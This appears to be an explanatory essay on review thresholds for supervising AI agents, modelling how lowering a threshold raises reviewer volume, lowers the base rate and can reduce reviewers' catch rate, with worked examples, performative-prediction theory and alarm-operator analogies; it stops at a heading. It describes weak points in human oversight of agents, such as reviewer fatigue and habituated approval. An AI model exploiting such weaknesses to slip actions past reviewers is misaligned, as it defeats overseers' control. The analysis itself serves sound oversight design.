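# How Review Thresholds, Review Volume and Reviewer Accuracy Affect One Another

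## What a review threshold does and how it is usually set

A review threshold is the risk score at or above which an item goes to a person for approval. Banks, hospitals and airports all use some version of one. More recently, review thresholds have been used to supervise AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The agent proposes an action, and separate software scores it for risk. Actions that score below the threshold go ahead at once, while the rest wait until a reviewer approves or rejects them.

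*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes review in its simplest form, with one score from 0 to 100 for each action and a single threshold. The toolkits developers use to build agents can already pause an agent for review, but they don't supply the threshold. According to Turan, developers usually choose it by intuition.

Working systems are more elaborate. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends letting an agent read data freely, asking one reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model at Meta, the owner of Facebook, scores every proposed code change for the chance that it will cause an incident in production. By default,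 a change from an AI source can skip human review only if it ranks among the safest 20 percent. For approved sources with a good record, the figure is 50 percent. In either case, the change must also pass fixed rules and a check by a language model. Meta at one point raised a review threshold from the safest 25 percent to the safest 50, so that fewer changes reached a person. It did so because the number of changes per developer had grown by 51 percent in a year and the share reviewed within 24 hours was dropping.

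### Volume, base rate and error rates

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 actions in a day, 10 of which would do harm. The reviewer stops 8 of those 10 and 19 of the 190 harmless ones. The review volume, the number of items a reviewer receives in a given period, is 200 a day. The base rate, the share of reviewed items that are harmful, is 5 percent. The catch rate, the share of reviewed harmful items that the reviewer stops, is 80 percent. The false rejection rate, the share of reviewed harmless items that the reviewer stops, is 10 percent.

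Marginal risk is the probability of harm of the least risky item that still goes to review. If every item with at least a 1 percent chance of harm goes to review, and some items are exactly at that threshold, the marginal risk is 1 percent even though the base rate is 5 percent. The two numbers are easy to confuse. Whoever sets the threshold needs to consider marginal risk to decide whether slightly less risky items are also worth reviewing. The base rate matters to reviewers because they see all the items together, and one in twenty is harmful.

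If the scores rank items correctly, lowering the threshold adds items that are less risky than any already in the pile, so volume goes up and the base rate goes down. The base rate falls more steeply with a good risk model, because most of the harmful items already have the highest scores. Adams and colleagues give an example of a goal for Meta's risk model, which is to flag 10 percent of code changes and catch 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Incidents would then be six times as common in the flagged group as in code changes generally. If Meta instead sent every change to a person, volume would grow tenfold and the base rate would fall to a sixth of what it was.

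### Sensitivity and criterion

A catch rate of 80 percent can result from different combinations of two factors. In signal detection theory, the standard account in psychology of how people pick out a signal from noise, these are sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell harmful items from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they reject items. The criterion is how much evidence of harm the reviewer requires before rejecting an item.

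Someone who sniffs a carton of milk to decide whether to throw it away has both a sensitivity and a criterion. A head cold lowers their sensitivity. Sour and fresh milk smell more alike, so they keep more sour milk and throw away more fresh milk. A dislike of waste raises their criterion. They can still smell the difference as well as before, but the milk has to smell worse before they throw it away, so they keep more sour milk and throw away less fresh milk.

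So a falling catch rate is ambiguous until one looks at false rejections. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this point about decades of vigilance experiments, in which people watch for rare targets and detect fewer of them over time. Psychologists have often inferred a loss of sensitivity from detection rates alone. But a loss of sensitivity should raise false alarms, whereas a higher criterion should lower them. If false alarms are close to zero from the start, they can hardly fall, and a rising criterion can't be distinguished from fading sensitivity. The same problem would arise with a reviewer who approves nearly everything an agent proposes, because that reviewer would make very few false rejections.

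The distinction matters for thresholds because volume and base rate need not act on the same part of the reviewer. Fatigue from a long queue could plausibly blunt sensitivity. The rarity of harm bears more directly on the criterion, since signal detection theory has a formula for where the criterion should sit and the base rate is one of its terms. (In medicine, confusingly, "sensitivity" is the name for the catch rate itself.)

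### The fixed-accuracy rule

The usual way to derive a threshold is to compare the cost of looking with the cost of not looking. Take an action that has probability p of doing harm, and let L be the loss if it does. Letting the action through unseen costs p × L on average. A review costs c, mostly the reviewer's time, and stops a harmful action with probability h, the catch rate. Some harm still gets past, so the expected cost with review is c + p × (1 − h) × L. Review is the cheaper course when

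c + p × (1 − h) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × h × L > c.

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents. Dividing both sides by hL gives the cut-off, p = c/(hL). Actions with a higher p should go to the reviewer, and those with a lower p should go ahead without review.

With L = $1,000, c = $5 and h = 0.8, the cut-off is 5/800, or 0.625 percent, which is one harmful action in 160. At that risk, letting the action through and reviewing it both cost $6.25 on average. The cost of reviewing is made up of $5 for the review and $1.25 for the harm that the reviewer misses. A perfect reviewer would lower the cut-off to 0.5 percent. A reviewer who caught only 40 percent of harmful actions would raise it to 1.25 percent, because each review would prevent less harm on average.

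This is the fixed-accuracy rule, which treats the reviewer's error rates as constants. The catch rate appears directly as h, and the false rejection rate enters through c. Stopping a harmless action causes delay or lost work, and the simplest way to count that loss is to add it to c. The amount added is the loss from one false rejection multiplied by how often false rejections happen, so c also depends on the reviewer's accuracy.

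The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of p. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for language models that must decide whether to act on their own prediction or pass the case to a person. The model should pass the case on when its chance of being correct falls below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. With a labour cost of $5 and an error cost of $1,000, that means below 99.5 percent, which is equivalent to the 0.5 percent cut-off for a perfect reviewer. The formula does not account for the person's mistakes, which is reasonable in this setting because the correct answer is defined as whatever the person prefers. However, the models often estimated p poorly, overestimating their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

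*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which models what share of an agent's actions to review, also leaves out reviewer error. It treats the cost of review as the only cost of a reviewed action. If errors stay where they occur, it is best to review every action when the expected harm of an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of review, and none otherwise. If errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next, reviewing only some actions can be best. In one example, reviewing about a fifth of actions is still worthwhile even though the harm per action is only a third of the review cost.

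### Constant accuracy in current work

Most people who write about human review would admit that assuming perfect reviewers is a simplification. The assumption that reviewers are equally accurate at any volume is easier to miss, because it appears even in work that carefully accounts for human error.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) considers software that reads invoices and bank statements, where a misplaced decimal point can be expensive, and states that human review is neither infallible nor free. A field in a document is correct with probability q, and after review it has a residual error probability r. Accepting the field unseen costs (1 − q) × L and reviewing it costs c + r × L, so reviewing is cheaper when q < 1 − r − c/L. If p = 1 − q and r = (1 − h) × p, the probability that the field is wrong and the reviewer misses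 the error, this condition becomes p > c/(hL), the rule above.

Lonkar then says that a practical model may have to add differences in skill between reviewers, correlated errors, queueing delay, and errors that reviewers themselves introduce. The list does not include an effect of the threshold on r, although queueing delay comes close. Lonkar does limit the share of documents that may go to review, to match the staff available. Up to that limit, however, the loss that remains after review depends only on the document, not on how many others the reviewer has to read that day, so in the model a team at 95 percent of capacity is exactly as accurate as one at 10 percent.

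In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Their system has two thresholds. It rejects cases that score below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person. Muric and Minton look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results for a fixed review budget. In their simulations, a bigger budget helps less as the budget grows, but it can't make results worse, because the reviewers are assumed to stay accurate however many cases they read.

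Muric and Minton say they deliberately assume that reviewers make no errors, because errors would obscure the structure they set out to study. They call the extension to imperfect reviewers "straightforward" and leave it to future work. That seems right if the error rate is constant, because their totals are sums over separate cases and a constant rate only scales some of the terms. But if the error rate depends on how many cases fall between the thresholds, the terms are no longer separate. Sending one more case to review then changes the expected result for all the others, and the curve, which before could only flatten, might bend down.

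The same assumption is common in research on learning to defer, the branch of machine learning that trains a system to choose between its own answer and a human expert's. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, criticise existing methods for treating experts as "static oracles with constant performance". Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, say much the same of most earlier work. Both groups are promoting alternatives, so they have some reason to stress the contrast, but the papers by Lonkar and by Muric and Minton support their criticism.

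### How the threshold can change its own inputs

A lower threshold raises review volume and lowers the base rate, the share of reviewed items that are harmful. The higher volume may tire or hurry the reviewer, and the lower base rate may lead the reviewer to expect no harm and to require more evidence before rejecting an item. Either change may lower the catch rate, which is used to calculate the threshold. If someone measures a catch rate of h = 0.8 under the old threshold and uses it to calculate a new, lower one, the catch rate may no longer be 0.8 once the new threshold is in use.

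Under the cost rule, a lower catch rate gives a higher cut-off, so an operator who recalculates sends the reviewer fewer items, which counteracts the original change. An operator who has promised a fixed level of reliability has reason to send more. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in businesses, treats the success rate of human review as a declared constant and calculates how many cases must go to a person to meet a reliability target. Lowering the assumed rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the average share under review by 23 percentage points, and 311 of 496 policies then send every case to a person. If reviewers also become less accurate as volume grows, sending them more cases lowers their success rate further.

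There is decent evidence that reviewers' accuracy changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. They also found nine people in an image-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions, but they picked these people out because their accuracy had declined, so the finding tells us little about how common decline is. Neither case involved a change in threshold, so neither tests whether such a change affects accuracy. The radiology figure also covers only false rejections, so it can't show on its own whether the catch rate fell.

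Models of fatigue don't settle the question either. Turan simulates a tiring reviewer rather than measuring a real one. Zhang and colleagues use curves that begin with a warm-up period, when accuracy improves with work, so over some range a lower threshold might improve the reviewer's accuracy.

Ordinary approval records don't show how often reviewers catch harmful actions, because a harmful action that a reviewer approved looks like any other approval until the damage shows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting known-bad items in the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers stop. It also recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. AWS advises operators to look for signs of reviewer fatigue and adjust the thresholds when they find them, but this gives no estimate of h. Meta's study of its own threshold change tracked automatic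 approvals, the pass rate at an automated verification stage, reversals and incidents, but not the human reviewers' catch rate.

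## A worked example with four groups of agent actions and one reviewer

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, and one reviewer checks some of them. A risk model sorts the actions into four groups and correctly estimates each group's risk. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Group | Actions a day | Share harmful | Harmful actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| B | 400 | 5% | 20 |
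| C | 1,500 | 1% | 15 |
| D | 8,000 | 0.1% | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 0.63% | 63 |

As before, a harmful action that goes ahead costs L = $1,000 and a review costs c = $5. The example ignores false rejections.

This example assumes that the reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful actions at 100 reviews a day, 80 percent at 500, 40 percent at 2,000 and 10 percent at 10,000. Research on hospital alerts and coding agents gives some reason to expect the catch rate to fall as volume rises, and research on baggage screening gives some reason to expect it to fall as harm becomes rarer. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people reviewing agents' code commented 28 percent less as their approvals rose, though comments are only a rough sign of scrutiny. The steepness of the decline in this example was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

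Lowering the threshold adds the groups to review in order of risk, starting with the riskiest. The number of harmful actions caught is the catch rate times the number under review. The loss is $1,000 for each harmful action that goes ahead plus $5 for each review.

| Groups under review | Reviews a day | Harmful actions under review | Base rate | Catch rate | Caught | Harmful actions that go ahead | Loss per day |
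|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 63 | $63,000 |
| A | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.9 | 18 | 45 | $45,500 |
| A, B | 500 | 40 | 8% | 0.8 | 32 | 31 | $33,500 |
| A, B, C | 2,000 | 55 | 2.75% | 0.4 | 22 | 41 | $51,000 |
| A, B, C, D | 10,000 | 63 | 0.63% | 0.1 | 6.3 | 56.7 | $106,700 |

The best choice is to review groups A and B. Reviewing everything costs far more than reviewing nothing, because the reviewer spends $50,000 worth of time to catch about six harmful actions.

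### Adding group C

A manager without this table starts by sending groups A and B to the reviewer and measures a catch rate of 0.8. At that rate, the fixed-accuracy rule puts the cut-off at 0.625 percent. Group C, at 1 percent, is above the cut-off and group D is well below it, so the manager adds C. If the catch rate stayed at 0.8, the reviewer would catch 44 of the 55 harmful actions, and the loss would fall to $29,000.

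With group C added, the reviewer catches 22 harmful actions and the loss rises to $51,000. The reviewer catches 6 of the 15 harmful actions in C, or 40 percent. But the reviewer now also catches only 40 percent of the harmful actions in A and B, which is 16 instead of 32. The actions in A and B are the same as before, but they now arrive among 1,500 others that are nearly all harmless.

Adding C can be a mistake even if the catch rate stays above 0.4. It reduces the number caught if the catch rate at 2,000 reviews is below 32/55, or about 0.58. Because the extra reviews cost $7,500 a day, it raises the total loss if the catch rate is below about 0.72, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.71 would be enough to increase the loss.

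The forecast of $29,000 could still come true with four reviewers handling 500 actions each, if volume alone causes the decline in accuracy. If the rarity of harm causes part of it, hiring won't fully restore accuracy, because harmful actions would still make up 2.75 percent of what each reviewer sees, instead of 8 percent.

### Recalculating the threshold

Suppose the manager measures the catch rate again, finds 0.4, and recalculates the cut-off. It rises to 1.25 percent, so C no longer qualifies. Dropping C saves $17,500 a day, rather than the $1,500 expected at a constant catch rate of 0.4, because the reviewer's catch rate returns to 0.8. When the manager next measures the catch rate and recalculates, the cut-off falls back to 0.625 percent, and the manager adds C again.

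This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Every measurement is accurate, and the manager applies the rule correctly each time. If the manager spends equal time at each threshold, the loss averages $42,250 a day. A manager who compared the actual losses would stop after one round, but would need to find out about the harmful actions the reviewer approved.

The manager could also review only part of C, chosen at random. Assume that the catch rate falls linearly from 0.8 at 500 reviews to 0.4 at 2,000. At 1,625 reviews, the catch rate is 0.5 and the cut-off is exactly 1 percent, which is the risk of an action in C. Under the rule, the manager then has no reason to review more or fewer actions. This threshold is a fixed point, meaning that applying the rule with the reviewer's resulting accuracy gives the same threshold again.

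At the fixed point, an average of 51.25 harmful actions a day come under review, and the reviewer catches half of them. The loss is $45,500, which is the same as from reviewing only group A and $12,000 more than from reviewing only groups A and B. It is also more than the average loss over the cycle.

Full recalculation doesn't lead to the fixed point of 1,625 reviews. At 1,600 reviews the catch rate is slightly above 0.5, so all of C appears worth reviewing, but at 1,650 it is slightly below and none of C does. A more cautious manager could reach the fixed point in small steps, for example by adding 100 reviews for every dollar by which p × h × L exceeds c. At 500 reviews the difference is $3, so the manager goes to 800, then 1,020, then 1,181, and gradually approaches 1,625. This would end the cycling, but here the steady loss is $3,250 a day higher than the average loss from cycling.

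The absence of a cycle is also poor evidence that a threshold is right. If the reviewer's catch rate at 2,000 reviews were 0.6, the cut-off would be 0.83 percent, so C would stay under review and each new measurement would confirm the manager's choice. Compared with reviewing A and B alone, the reviewer would catch one more harmful action, for a total of 33, but the loss would be $6,500 higher, at $40,000.

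### The cost that the fixed-accuracy rule leaves out

Let V be the number of reviews a day, starting with the riskiest actions. H(V) is the number of harmful actions among them, h(V) is the catch rate, and p(V) is the marginal risk. If N harmful actions occur in total, the daily loss is

L × (N − h(V) × H(V)) + c × V.

One more review has three effects. It costs c. It brings p more harmful actions under review on average, of which the reviewer catches a share h. And it changes the catch rate by h′, the slope of h, for every harmful action already under review. If the catch rate falls with volume, these effects balance when

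p·h·L = c + L·H·|h′|.

This condition holds at the joint optimum, the threshold that minimizes total loss when its effect on the reviewer's accuracy is included. The left side is the value of the harm the reviewer catches in the additional item. The right side is the cost of reviewing that item plus the extra harm the reviewer misses in all the other items as a result. The fixed-accuracy rule omits the last term.

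If the catch rate falls in a straight line between 500 and 2,000 reviews, it drops by 0.4 in total, or about 0.00027 per review. The first action from C brings a benefit of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000, or $8. It costs $5 in reviewer time and 40 × 0.00027 × $1,000, or about $10.67, in harm missed elsewhere. If the catch rate also falls in a straight line between 100 and 500 reviews, the last action from B brings a benefit of $40 at a full cost of $15. So the manager should include all of B and none of C. The benefit and full cost are never exactly equal, because the risk of the next action drops from 5 percent to 1 percent where B ends.

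The fixed-accuracy rule's fixed point therefore involves too much review whenever the catch rate falls with volume. At the fixed point, p·h·L equals c, so one more review adds L·H·|h′| to the loss, and one fewer saves about that much. At 1,625 reviews, this is $13.67 per review. Beyond the fixed point, p and h are no higher, so p·h·L stays at or below c and further review only adds to the loss. The joint optimum is therefore at a lower volume.

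The result reverses in the warm-up phase that Zhang and colleagues assume, where h′ is positive. A manager using the fixed-accuracy rule would then review too little.

The condition also shows that even a small fall in accuracy may outweigh the benefit of more reviews. Ignoring the cost of reviewing, another review raises the number of harmful actions caught if H grows proportionally faster than h falls, that is, if p/H is greater than |h′|/h. With A and B under review, the base rate is 8 percent and the next action has a 1 percent chance of harm. Adding 1 percent to the volume therefore adds only an eighth of 1 percent to the number of harmful actions under review. If this makes the catch rate fall by more than an eighth of 1 percent, the reviewer catches fewer harmful actions in total. A sharper risk model lowers this limit.

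To apply the joint condition, the manager needs to know both h and its slope, h′. The manager can't estimate the slope from a measurement at one threshold, but can estimate it roughly from measurements at two volumes, although the estimate may not hold outside the range between them.

### When recalculation settles down

Real risk scores usually vary more smoothly than four groups do, and recalculation can then converge. Suppose that in each period t the manager measures the catch rate at the current volume and chooses the next volume so that

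p(V_next) × h(V_now) × L = c.

Near the fixed point, a volume that is slightly too high lowers the catch rate by some percentage. To keep the product constant, the manager has to raise the marginal risk by the same percentage, which means cutting the volume. How large a cut this requires depends on how steeply marginal risk falls with volume. To a first approximation, the next error is the present one multiplied by

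−(h′/h) / (p′/p).

Both slopes are negative, so their ratio is positive and the minus sign makes the errors alternate between too much review and too little. They shrink when

|h′/h| < |p′/p|.

Recalculation settles down if, as volume rises, the catch rate falls by a smaller proportion than marginal risk does. Marginal risk is constant within group C, so any decline in the catch rate violates this condition, and the manager swings between reviewing all of C and none of it.

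For a smooth case, let the marginal risk be 10/V, which is 2 percent at 500 reviews and 0.5 percent at 2,000. Let the catch rate be 0.8 × √(500/V), which again gives 0.8 at 500 and 0.4 at 2,000. With the same costs, the manager's next volume is 2,000 times the latest catch rate. Starting from 500, the sequence is 1,600, 894, 1,196, 1,034 and 1,112, and it converges on about 1,086. Each volume is roughly half as far from 1,086 as the previous one, because the catch rate falls with the square root of volume while marginal risk falls in direct proportion to it. If marginal risk fell only with the fourth root of volume, each error would be roughly twice the previous one, and the swings would grow until the manager was reviewing nearly everything or nearly nothing.

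The results at the fixed point are worse than at 500 reviews, even though the process converges there. If the first 500 reviews contain 40 harmful actions, as before, the reviewer catches 32 of them at that volume. At the fixed point of 1,086 reviews, the catch rate falls to about 0.54, so the reviewer catches about 26 of 48 harmful actions. The daily loss is roughly $9,000 higher than at 500 reviews.

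### A manager with a harm target

The loop can also run in one direction. Suppose the manager has promised that no more than 25 harmful actions a day will go ahead. With A and B under review, 31 do. To keep the promise, the reviewer would have to catch 38, which at a catch rate of 0.8 requires 47.5 harmful actions under review. A and B contain only 40, so the manager adds C and expects the number that go ahead to fall to 19. Instead it rises to 41, because the extra volume lowers the reviewer's catch rate to 0.4.

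The manager now measures a catch rate of 0.4. At that rate, the reviewer would have to see 95 harmful actions to catch 38, but there are only 63. If accuracy stayed constant, the manager could get closest to that target by having everything reviewed, and 37.8 harmful actions would be expected to go ahead. The manager therefore adds group D to the review, and the number of harmful actions that go ahead rises to 56.7.

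The reviewer and the risks are the same as in the cycling case, but a lower catch rate leads to less review under the cost rule and more under a harm target. No threshold in the example meets the target, since even the best lets 31 harmful actions through. To meet it, the manager would need a better risk model, a better reviewer or more reviewers. A fixed review budget, as in the model by Muric and Minton, would at least keep review from growing past the budgeted volume.

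A harm target is unstable exactly when sending the reviewer more items reduces the number of harmful actions the reviewer stops. Near a volume at which the manager just meets the target, each error is the previous one multiplied by H·|h′|/(p·h). This factor is positive, so the volume keeps moving in the same direction. Errors shrink if the factor is less than 1, which happens exactly when one more review raises the total number caught.

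The sensitivity analysis in *READY or Not* gives an idea of how strongly a target can respond to a weaker reviewer. It covers 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit cases, in which an agent answers a question about a patient's record, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. The agent also gives its confidence in the answer, and answers below a confidence threshold go to a clinician. Reliability, the share of cases that end with the right answer, is

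(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × success rate of review).

The success rate of review is the chance that a case sent to a clinician ends with the right answer, so it is a broader measure than the catch rate. The analysis chooses a threshold under each of five assumed success rates, for 31 reliability targets and all 16 systems. No clinicians reviewed the cases. The average share of cases sent to review is 39 percent with perfect reviewers, 53 percent at a success rate of 0.90, and 76 percent at 0.80.

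The effect of lowering the assumed reviewer success rate differs a lot between systems. At a target of 76 percent, lowering the rate from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the share of cases under review from 39 percent to 100 percent for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the share stays at 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. This is partly because most systems use only a limited number of confidence levels, so the threshold moves in jumps. In these data, the assumed reviewer success rate of 0.90 is higher than the accuracy of the accepted answers at any threshold, so no policy can be more reliable than reviewing every case.

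This is the half of the example's loop in which a weaker reviewer leads to more review. *READY or Not* does include a general formula in which the success rate varies with the threshold, because different thresholds select cases of different difficulty. It leaves out any effect of workload on the clinicians.

One can still estimate how strong that effect would have to be. Between success rates of 0.90 and 0.80, each percentage point lost adds about 2.3 points to the average share under review. If each extra point of review then lowered the success rate by more than about 0.43 of a point, each recalculation would raise the share under review by more than the last. This estimate is rough because it averages over very different systems and targets, but it suggests that the decline wouldn't need to be extreme.

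The break-even rate that *READY or Not* reports for each system is more useful for setting a threshold. It is the lowest success rate of review at which the chosen policy still meets its target. The rate is 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5, which sends 30 percent of cases to review, and 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which sends 42 percent. If clinicians really succeed 90 percent of the time before the policy starts, Sonnet's policy would still meet its target if their success rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Luna's could tolerate a fall of only one point.

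### Performative prediction

Machine learning has a general theory of this kind of loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank predicts a high risk of default, so it charges the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, which changes the data again.

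The theory distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each possible model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce. For a review threshold, the stable point corresponds to the fixed point of the fixed-accuracy rule, and the optimal point to the joint optimum.

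A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the stable and optimal values of a model's parameter can differ. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, so its parameter θ influences the coin through ε. With squared error as the loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, these are about 0.22 and 0.25. The optimal model makes a somewhat more extreme prediction because that makes the coin more predictable, an advantage that retraining on past flips ignores. The fixed-accuracy rule ignores the same kind of effect, but in the review example the effect is harmful.

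Their main theorem gives a condition for retraining to converge. It uses three quantities:

- ε, how far the data shift for a given change in the model;
- γ, how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum;
- β, how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, that factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point.

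The stability condition for review thresholds is a local version of this. At a constant catch rate, the slope of the loss with respect to volume is c − p·h·L. This slope changes with volume at the rate L·h·|p′|, which corresponds to γ, and with the catch rate at the rate L·p, which corresponds to β. The catch rate changes with volume at the rate |h′|, which corresponds to ε. Substituting these into εβ/γ gives |h′/h| divided by |p′/p|, the same ratio as before.

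The four-group example can fail to settle in two ways, and both have counterparts in the 2020 paper. If the manager can only add or drop whole groups, no threshold is a fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. If the manager can review part of C, a fixed point exists at 1,625 reviews, but recalculation jumps from one side of it to the other because the loss at a constant catch rate is a straight line within group C and is therefore always lowest at one end. The paper proves that with a straight-line loss, retraining can alternate around a stable point forever, even when the model influences the data very weakly.

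Farina and Perdomo (2026) report in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that jumps of this kind are common where people act on a cut-off. They cite public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is just below a cut-off receive extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that point. They propose choosing at random among a series of models instead of committing to one. They prove that this mixture becomes stable, however the data respond, if the models come from a "no-regret" algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps much as the cautious manager adjusts the volume, is one such algorithm for many common losses.

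Finding a stable mixture matters less to a manager than finding the optimal one. A stable mixture is only the best response to the accuracy that reviewers showed under it, and a different threshold might have kept them more accurate. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the model influences the data weakly and the loss function is strongly curved. Neither condition holds in group C, where the gap between the two points is 1,125 reviews and $12,000 a day. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) finds that when a firm retrains its model on decisions people made with the model's help, the process can improve or deteriorate on its way to a stable point.

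Finding a stable point can be very hard in systems with many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the problem becomes PPAD-hard just beyond the range where retraining is guaranteed to converge, which means that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Finding the stable point is much easier for a single threshold under the cost rule, because p·h·L falls as volume rises. The manager can test a volume in the middle of a range, check whether p·h·L is above or below c, and discard half the range each time. Other kinds of feedback can produce more than one fixed point even for a single threshold, as in the model of congested review in *Queue & AI* (2026).

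Finding the optimal point is harder for a different reason, which is that the loss can have more than one low point once the reviewer's response is included. A manager who improves the threshold in small steps may therefore stop at the wrong one. With only a few candidate thresholds, the manager could try each and compare the actual losses. That avoids estimating h′, but it means running the bad thresholds too, and each day with C under review costs $17,500 more than a day without it.

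Such a trial must also last long enough for the reviewer's accuracy to settle. Both the example and the 2020 framework assume that the response to a threshold doesn't depend on what came before. A reviewer who has spent a month approving nearly everything might not return to a catch rate of 0.8 on the day the manager drops group C. A manager who measured too soon would then underestimate how accurate the reviewer can be at 500 reviews a day.

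## An automatic alarm checked by an operator

In a power plant's control room, automatic equipment sounds an alarm when its readings cross a threshold. An operator then checks the data and confirms or dismisses the alarm. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models this arrangement, which is also common in automated factories and on airliner flight decks. The alarm threshold is a review threshold, because it determines what the operator checks. Confirming a real alarm corresponds to stopping a harmful action, so the operator's catch rate is the share of real alarms that the operator confirms.

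Sorkin and Woods treat the equipment and the operator as two noisy detectors whose information is partly correlated. If both rely on the same faulty thermometer, for example, the operator will tend to repeat the alarm's mistakes. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, express the pair's performance in terms of five inputs: the alarm's sensitivity, the operator's sensitivity, the alarm's threshold, the operator's criterion, and the correlation between their information. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between the average reading when something is wrong and the average when nothing is, so a detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than guessing.

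Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold isn't the best one for the alarm and the operator together. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's monitoring strategy. An operator who is also flying a plane might check every alarm thoroughly, or might glance at most of them and ignore some. Sorkin and Woods conclude that designers could improve performance a great deal by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, infer from this analysis that the pair may outperform the operator alone only if the alarm has a fairly low false alarm rate.

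### One alarm at two thresholds

Suppose an alarm with a d′ of 2 monitors 1,000 periods, and something is wrong in 10 of them. The alarm detects 95 percent of these events at a low threshold and 80 percent at a high one. The operator checks only the alarms. The operator's catch rates are invented, and the rest follows from the usual assumption that readings are normally distributed.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
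|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 9.5 | 8 |
| False alarms | 358 | 122 |
| All alarms | 367 | 130 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 2.6% | 6.1% |
| Operator's catch rate | 60% | 90% |
| Events the pair detects | 5.7 | 7.2 |

Lowering the threshold adds 237 alarms, of which 1.5 are real on average. But the alarm and operator together detect fewer events, because the operator now dismisses more of the real alarms. The operator would need to catch about 76 percent of the real alarms at the low threshold for the two to detect as many events as before.

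The low threshold is best for the alarm alone if missing an event is as bad as acting on about 360 false alarms. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the alarm alone has a total loss of 538 at the low threshold and 842 at the high one. With the operator, the loss from missed events, not counting false alarms, is 1,548 at the low threshold and 1,008 at the high one. The high threshold is therefore better for the pair, even if the operator wrongly confirms all 122 false alarms at the high threshold and none at the low one.

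At that ratio, though, acting on every alarm without this operator would be better still, because the operator dismisses too many real events. The operator is more useful when misses carry less weight. If a miss counts as much as 72 false alarms, the high threshold is best for the alarm alone, with a loss of 266. With the operator, the loss is 202 plus 1 for each false alarm confirmed, so the operator helps if they dismiss at least half of the 122 false alarms.

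Sorkin and Woods also found that the pair may be able to reach only a narrow range of detection and error rates. The example suggests one way this could happen. At a high threshold, the pair can't detect more events than the alarm does. At a low threshold, the alarm detects nearly all events, but the operator dismisses more of them. A plant that needs to detect 90 percent of events might then have no suitable threshold, like the manager with a harm target in the four-group example.

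### The effect of an operator with constant accuracy

If the operator's accuracy didn't depend on the threshold, the best threshold for the alarm and operator together would be lower than the best one for the alarm alone. Suppose the operator always confirms 90 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones, and that checking takes negligible time. An extra false alarm then does a tenth as much harm on average as it would without the operator, who dismisses nine in ten, while an extra real alarm keeps nine tenths of its value. If a miss is still as bad as 360 false alarms, the alarm should sound whenever the odds of a real event are better than 1 to 3,240, instead of 1 to 360.

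The alarm would then sound in about 774 of the 1,000 periods and detect 99.7 percent of events, and a designer using the fixed-accuracy rule would expect the alarm and operator together to detect 9 of the 10 events. If the operator's catch rate falls as alarms become more frequent, the designer has moved the threshold in the wrong direction, for the reason given by the joint first-order condition in the four-group example.

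### How far an ideal operator's catch rate would fall

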